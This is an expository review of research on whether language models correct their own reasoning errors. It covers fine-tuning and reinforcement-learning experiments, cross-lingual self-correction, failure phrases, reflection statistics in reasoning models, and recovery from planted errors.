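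The two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behavior directly. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used particular behaviors, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen if the examples included backtracking. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

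Example solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, provided they contained the right behaviors. Correct answers were evidently unnecessary in the examples, because the reward could later favor attempts in which checking and backtracking led to one. Giving the model more space to write was not enough. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning, left Llama at about 30% to 35%.

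The empty examples also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviors that had helped it. Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning can therefore suppress behaviors that a base model already has, and reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily restore them. This is some of the most direct evidence that post-training can make revision rarer, though the examples were far more extreme than ordinary polished answers.

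Gandhi and colleagues then sampled 200,000 documents from two pretraining collections of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent, which agrees with the argument that published writing contains few corrections. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from documents that did contain these behaviors. After the same reinforcement learning, this model matched Qwen. A control model, trained on an equal amount of mathematical text with few such behaviors, improved only a little.

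The experiment's pretraining data looks a lot like fine-tuning data. Another Qwen model rewrote every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and for the enriched set it had instructions to include the behaviors. The control documents went through nearly the same rewriting, so the format can't explain the difference.

Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well. A player can see at once that 280 is not 32, and most attempts fail, so trying again is the main way to win. Habits that help in Countdown may help much less when the error is hard to see, as in the pencil problem.

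Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining in ordinary math. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on their five tests from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the model was first given continued pretraining on mathematical text, reinforcement learning raised its score from 6.0% to 14.8%. With further training on questions joined to their answers before reinforcement learning, it reached 20.7%. But these tests measured accuracy, not self-correction, and the extra text taught mathematics as well as any habits of checking.

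### Self-correction in Korean

A model can also have an ability in one language and fail to use it in another. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong solutions to math problems and asked them to correct the errors. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 67.8% of the time in English but only 34.7% in Korean. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 73.4% in English and 39.3% in Korean.

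Kim and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning in Korean. To test the result, they collected 200 problems that a model had first answered wrongly, 100 from each of two sets. They showed the model its wrong solutions and counted how often it found and corrected its mistake. In a second version of the experiment, they tuned a small number of the model's neurons to prepare it for the reinforcement learning.

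Kim and colleagues chose the neurons by switching each one off and measuring how much its layer's output changed on Korean text. They took 100 of the most important ones from the early layers, where the models seem to map Korean onto representations they also use for English. Switching off 100 such neurons in Llama cut its Korean self-correction from 34.7% to 8.8%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The team trained the chosen neurons on up to 1,000 solutions that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had written, each moving from English through a mix of the two languages to Korean.

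| Model and test | Errors corrected: reinforcement learning only | Errors corrected: neurons tuned first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs existing reasoning ability to build on, and that the tuning connected Korean questions to an ability the models already had in English. The number of tuned neurons supports this, since 100 seem too few to hold a new skill in mathematics.

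But the tuning examples contained self-corrections, so they could have taught the habit of correcting as well as the connection between languages. A comparison with Korean solutions without corrections would have separated these two effects. Other ways of training on the same examples, including LoRA, led to fewer corrections after reinforcement learning, so the examples alone don't explain the result.

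Oddly, Qwen3-8B corrected almost nothing on GSM8K, with or without the tuning. Kim and colleagues think it can solve most of these problems without needing a correction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a test made up of problems the model had failed, unless the model solved them afresh without mentioning the mistake. In that case, the low figure reflects how rarely the model revised openly and is a poor measure of how often it recovered.

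### Phrases that mark a failure

In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) looked for failures that remain after reinforcement learning by searching models' responses for short phrases linked to wrong answers. For OLMo2-1B, a small model trained on grade-school word problems, these phrases included "Let's recheck" and "there's a mistake". Late in training, about 6% of the responses with either phrase reached the right answer, compared with 44% of the responses with none of the phrases linked to wrong answers.

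A model may write "Let's recheck" because it has already made a mistake, so the phrases don't necessarily cause the failures. But they do show that this model's rechecking seldom corrected its mistakes, and reinforcement learning did little to change that. Over 210 steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to 47%, while the share of responses containing a failure phrase stayed between 5% and 7%. Success after those phrases improved only as fast as overall accuracy.

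The models often had the necessary knowledge. On 46% of the questions where a response contained a failure phrase, at least one of the model's five responses was right. Each phrase also typically occurred in tens of thousands of documents from OLMo2's midtraining data, so a shortage of the phrases in pretraining doesn't explain the failures either. Wang and Chen write that the model had seen the phrase many times but had not learned what to do after it.

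To fix this, they collected passages containing the failure phrases from OLMo2's training text, continued pretraining on 35 million tokens of them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. As a control, they used the same amount of text containing neutral phrases such as "step 1". The targeted text did better than the control in 10 of 11 comparisons, but the gains were small. OLMo2-1B reached 38.2% on GSM8K when trained on the targeted text before midtraining, compared with 36.2% for the control and 37.4% with no extra text. Repeated runs varied by about a point, so the advantage over no extra text could be due to chance.

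The results for individual phrases are more relevant to self-correction. The table compares reinforcement learning with and without the targeted text. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the failure phrases named mathematical operations.

| Model and phrase | Success after the phrase: without | With | Responses containing it: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, "Let's recheck" | 5.6% | 6.3% | 591 | 2,166 |
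| OLMo2-1B, "there's a mistake" | 6.2% | 8.1% | 745 | 839 |
| Qwen3-4B, "the inverse of A" | 0% | 49.9% | 56 | 2,219 |
| Qwen3-4B, "Then, the derivative of" | 0% | 62.1% | 44 | 335 |

After the extra training, OLMo2-1B proposed to recheck its work almost four times as often, but its success rate when it did so barely rose. Wang and Chen's explanation is that a passage can show how to invert a matrix, because the procedure is always the same, but can't show what went wrong in a different problem. Qwen3-4B's improvement is probably overstated, because the model used "the inverse of A" about 40 times as often as before, and many of the new uses may have been in easier questions.

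This seems to conflict with the Countdown results, where text containing verification and backtracking helped a great deal. However, the games made checking easy, and the rewritten documents showed the whole process. Passages that merely contain "Let's recheck" may end in a useful check, a vague reassurance or nothing at all. In Ye and colleagues' retry data, too, a correct continuation immediately followed every false start. Complete corrections probably help much more than the phrases that introduce them.

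### New behavior or more of the old

In most of these experiments, reinforcement learning made an existing behavior frequent, but the behavior can be very rare at the start. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B reflects in 0.6% of its responses. DeepSeek sampled 512 responses per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. If the rate stayed at 0.6% throughout that training, about 32,000 responses would contain a reflection. A researcher reading a few dozen responses from the base model might see none and conclude that training had created the behavior.

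A sudden rise in a behavior during training doesn't show that the behavior is new, because steady growth in its odds can look sudden on a graph. For example, if each training step raised the odds of a reflection by 1%, a model that began by reflecting 0.6% of the time would need about 220 steps to reach 5% but only about 300 more to reach 50%.

Wang and Chen's results on MATH support the same conclusion. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right. By that measure, a small Qwen3 model solved 91.2% of 500 problems before reinforcement learning and 90.6% after it, although its accuracy on a single attempt rose greatly. The training made the model answer correctly more often but did not increase the number of problems it could solve. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar pattern in a model that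 draws pictures and then revises them.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a general limit. Wang and Chen cite studies in which longer training, or training that moves from easier to harder problems, let models solve problems they previously could not. A fixed number of attempts is also an imprecise measure of what a model can do, since a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts will usually not appear in 32.

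If reinforcement learning adds anything, it is probably better judgment about when to revise. Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's revisions changed whether its answer to a MATH problem was right in 102 cases, and 23 of those changes were from wrong to right. After training, 29 of 36 were. Simply learning to revise more or less often would not have improved that ratio so much.

Even this improvement may come partly from undoing the effects of earlier post-training. If Gemini 1.5 Flash at first changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones because it had learned in earlier post-training to back down when questioned, SCoRe's penalty for such changes would have reduced that habit.

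## Whether the reflections of reasoning models correct errors

Reasoning models have only a small blind spot, and reinforcement learning makes words like "Wait" common in their text. But a model can write "Wait, let me check" and then repeat its earlier answer. Researchers have compared models' answers before and after such text to find out how much of it corrects errors.

### Checks after the first answer

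*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to competition math problems from five datasets. Another language model then listed every line in each solution that stated an answer to the problem, right or wrong. Kang and colleagues call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

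Suppose a model calculates that a shop sold 368 pencils, checks and gets 368 again, then tries another method and gets 378, the correct answer. The model has produced three candidate answers and two reflections. The first reflection is confirmatory because it repeats the previous answer, and it would still be confirmatory if that answer were right. The second is corrective because it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. A reflection can also replace one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

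More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected an error. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of each model's tokens but raised its average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including the many that had nothing to correct, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models fail to correct their errors. On Math500, the easiest of the five sets, Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 92.2% of the time, and the model wrote about six reflections per solution. In 100 solutions, there would be almost 600 reflections but only about 8 wrong first answers. If the model had corrected all 8, just 1.3% of its reflections would have been corrective.

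A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues publish give a net version of it, which counts repaired answers minus spoiled ones:

$$\text{net repair} = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy}}{100 - \text{first accuracy}}$$

The table gives the minimum share of wrong answers that were repaired. It also gives the maximum share of reflections that could have been corrective, assuming each wrong first answer needed one correction. All figures are percentages.

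| Model and test | First answer right | Final answer right | Corrective reflections if every error were repaired | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Math500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 1.3 | 67 |
| Qwen3-8B, Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 5.4 | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 11.8 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, Math500 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 0.9 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 3 |
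| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 33.8 | 35.4 | 31 | 2 |

So on easy problems, a model can repair most of its wrong answers even if only a tiny share of its reflections are corrective. On AIME 2025, a hard competition, the models made many errors and corrected few of them. Averaged over the five tests, net repair ranged from 7% to 19% across models.

The Math500 figures are probably too high. People who checked a sample of the extracted answers judged about 6% to be extracted wrongly, and only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on Math500 counted as wrong. Some of those first answers may have counted as wrong only because they were misread, so that the final answer seemed to correct them.

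Another experiment in the paper gives a rough check. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first answer and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning there. Qwen3-8B then scored 94.4% on Math500, compared with 97.4% when it could continue, so continuing corrected about half of the errors. On AIME 2025, continuing corrected about 17%. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average and saved 30% of the tokens, so the later reflections do correct some errors but use many tokens to do it.

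Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reach a harsher verdict. They compared the first complete solution in a model's reasoning with the alternative solutions that followed. On AIME 2025, their counts imply that the later solutions repaired 5% to 8% of wrong first ones, and on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, 1% to 4%. (They report that later solutions fail to fix an error 75% to 83% of the time, but that figure also counts cases in which the first solution was right.)

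These repair rates are similar to the lower ones in the table, but the findings on damage differ. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that right solutions were followed by wrong ones almost three times as often as the reverse, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small net gain for the same model on the same test. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues seem to have judged each alternative solution on its own, and a model can write a wrong alternative but still return to its first answer at the end.

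### Checks that repeat the error

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 kinds, mostly with the help of a language model. The most common kind of reflection was only a check for mistakes. Steps that examined why an attempt had failed, or changed the strategy as a result, were much rarer.

When DeepSeek-R1 checked answers it had already given, it corrected only five wrong ones, and all five corrections changed the format rather than the reasoning. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Formatting could also explain some of the corrections on Math500, though Kang and colleagues tested a later version of R1.

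Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning just after that answer and told the model, with examples, to work out the cause of the failure, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. The model now reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

That is a large improvement, but its cause is unclear. The paper reports no control in which the models simply tried again, and some fresh attempts would have succeeded. Asking for the cause of a failure also reveals that the answer was wrong. Because all 62 initial answers were wrong, the experiment couldn't measure how many right answers the same instruction would make wrong.

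Even an explicit hint that something is wrong may not lead a model to correct its error. Jiang and colleagues inserted such hints into Qwen3-8B's reasoning after the model had made an early mistake. Sometimes it made what they call a fake correction, in which it edits the text but continues from the old error. In the pencil problem, it might write "Wait, 17 × 24 is 408" and then subtract 30 from 398.

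When the hint came during the first solution, 67% of the responses were true corrections and 32% were fake. When it came during a later solution, about 5% were true corrections, 64% were fake, and 31% left the error alone. Later hints were also further from the mistake, so distance could explain part of the drop in true corrections.

Chen and colleagues found some improvement in a newer model, MiniMax-M2. Self-checking made up a larger share of its correct solutions than of its incorrect ones, which was not true of R1. This is only a correlation, and MiniMax-M2 still seldom looked for the cause of an error.

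### A second attempt at an open-ended task

Math problems have one right answer, which may make correction easier. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a task with many acceptable answers. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In one example, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. People tend to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The new questions had to be clear and fairly simple, and couldn't be copies of existing ones.

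Other language models judged the results. Whenever a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain why, write itself some advice and try again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%. But when a new attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before 85% of the time. Since a few kinds of failure were very common, chance alone would have produced a repeat about 75% of the time. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

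Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from trying again. The result with plain retries supports this better than the 85% figure, which leaves out every attempt that succeeded. The judges also agreed only moderately with human raters. Since the models learned which questions they had failed, the test shows little about whether they would have noticed the failures themselves.

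The five reasoning models did no better than the other three. Weatherhead and colleagues report smaller gains for the reasoning models (3.6 points compared with 11.1), but their results for individual models average to a gain of about 22 points in both groups. Training on math and code may not have taught the reasoning models to check their work against rules like "don't copy".

### Recovery from planted errors

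Reasoning models look much better in experiments with injected errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) first repeated the test by Tyen and colleagues, in which a model has to find the first mistake in a written solution. The table gives the percentage of mistakes each model located. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only one is a reasoning model.

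| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

So the difficulty of locating errors, which looked like a basic limit in 2023, is now much less severe. But these models were checking text they had been given, not their own replies.

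In the main experiment, von Recum and colleagues therefore changed the models' own reasoning. They cut it off at one of five points, inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or some other disturbance, and let the model continue from there eight times. Nine open models still solved most problems. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps were inserted, with some of the model's own reasoning between them.

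Rewording the earlier reasoning without adding an error did more consistent harm. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt. Afterward, the share of the models' sentences that expressed doubt about what came before fell from about 15% to about 8%, and the models stopped sooner and made more mistakes. Expressions of doubt therefore seem to affect the reasoning, although the rewording may have changed other things too. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step, by contrast, helped by less than one percentage point on logic problems.

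The near-perfect recovery is limited evidence because every model had already solved all the problems without interference. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found a larger effect from a wrong first step inserted at the start of a model's thinking. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%, though the large Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied how the same models handle planted errors and their own errors. They inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the thinking and compared the conclusion of the thinking with the answer that followed. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ended their thinking with a wrong result and then gave the right answer. These models corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected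 it openly in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on a set of harder problems.

The models rarely recovered in this way when their own thinking went wrong. Phan and colleagues report that they did so on at most 1.9% of all problems. Among only the GSM8K problems on which the thinking had gone wrong, the recovery rate was between 5% and 11%, still far below the rate for planted errors.

The selection effect described earlier would produce this contrast, since planted errors are usually in problems that the model can solve. The same model can therefore often recover from planted errors but rarely correct the ones it makes itself.

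These measurements come mostly from open models released in 2025, and none of them separates correction from a better first attempt in the leading models of 2026. Closed models are harder to test this way because, as *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* notes, their interfaces generally don't let researchers insert a step into the model's thinking. High benchmark scores don't show that a model corrects itself, because it gets the same score for avoiding an error as for fixing it.

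### What outcome rewards teach

Rewarding a model only for its final answer could teach it the form of checking, help it get more first answers right, or teach it to correct wrong ones when it reflects. Each of these effects would produce a different change during training.

| What the model learns | Amount of checking | First answers | Share of comparable errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form of checking | Rises | No more accurate | Unchanged |
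| Better first attempts | May rise or fall | More accurate | Unchanged |
| Real repair | May rise or fall | May not change | Rises |

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. These results mostly fit the explanation that reinforcement learning improves first answers rather than correction. But better first answers leave fewer errors, so even the same gain from reflection means that the model corrects a slightly larger share of them.

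Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary assistants on reasoning models' solutions, which they cut off after one to six candidate answers. All the training sets had the same number of tokens. With solutions by Qwen3-8B, training on six candidate answers instead of one raised final accuracy by about 4 points, 3.75 from better first answers and 0.3 from reflection. With solutions by DeepSeek-R1, reflection contributed more, 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained.

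Most of that text repeated a right answer, so it offered little practice at correction. Kang and colleagues therefore varied the share of training solutions that contained a corrective reflection, from none to all. The models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%. Ye and colleagues' retry data may have worked better because a correction immediately followed every wrong step. A long solution with one corrective reflection may contain many confirmatory ones, and it also trains the model to write the wrong answer in full.

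A bigger problem for Kang and colleagues' conclusion is that they divide the text at the first answer and don't count corrections made before it. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24 as one step of a problem. It writes 398, adds "Wait, that's 408", and then gives 378 as its first answer to the whole problem, which is right. The model has corrected itself, but their method records only a right first answer. An increase in first-answer accuracy could therefore come partly from more corrections of this kind. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B reflected more often and more deeply in its first solution than in later ones, so the method may miss much of the useful correction.

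Some evidence counts against that possibility. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked mid-reasoning changes of strategy across more than a million responses and hundreds of training checkpoints. These changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. However, accuracy rose when they triggered a change at a point where the model was uncertain. A change of strategy is a larger step than fixing a product, so small repairs could still have become more common.

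The reward helps explain why so many checks confirm the first answer. Suppose a model checks its answer in 100 rewarded responses, and its first answer was right in 97 of them. Training then reinforces 97 checks that confirmed an answer and only three that corrected one. Training also penalizes a check that changes a right answer to a wrong one, but it adds no penalty when a check fails to fix a wrong answer, because the response would have earned no reward anyway. A model whose first answers are usually right can therefore earn high rewards while checking often and rarely changing an answer.

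Rewarding the reflection itself may work better. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) first fine-tunes a model on its own critiques, keeping those that pass a check against the right answer, and then rewards good reflection during reinforcement learning. It reports better accuracy and self-correction, but the fine-tuning helped small models less. It also warns that the trained model may become too cautious and try to correct steps that were already right.
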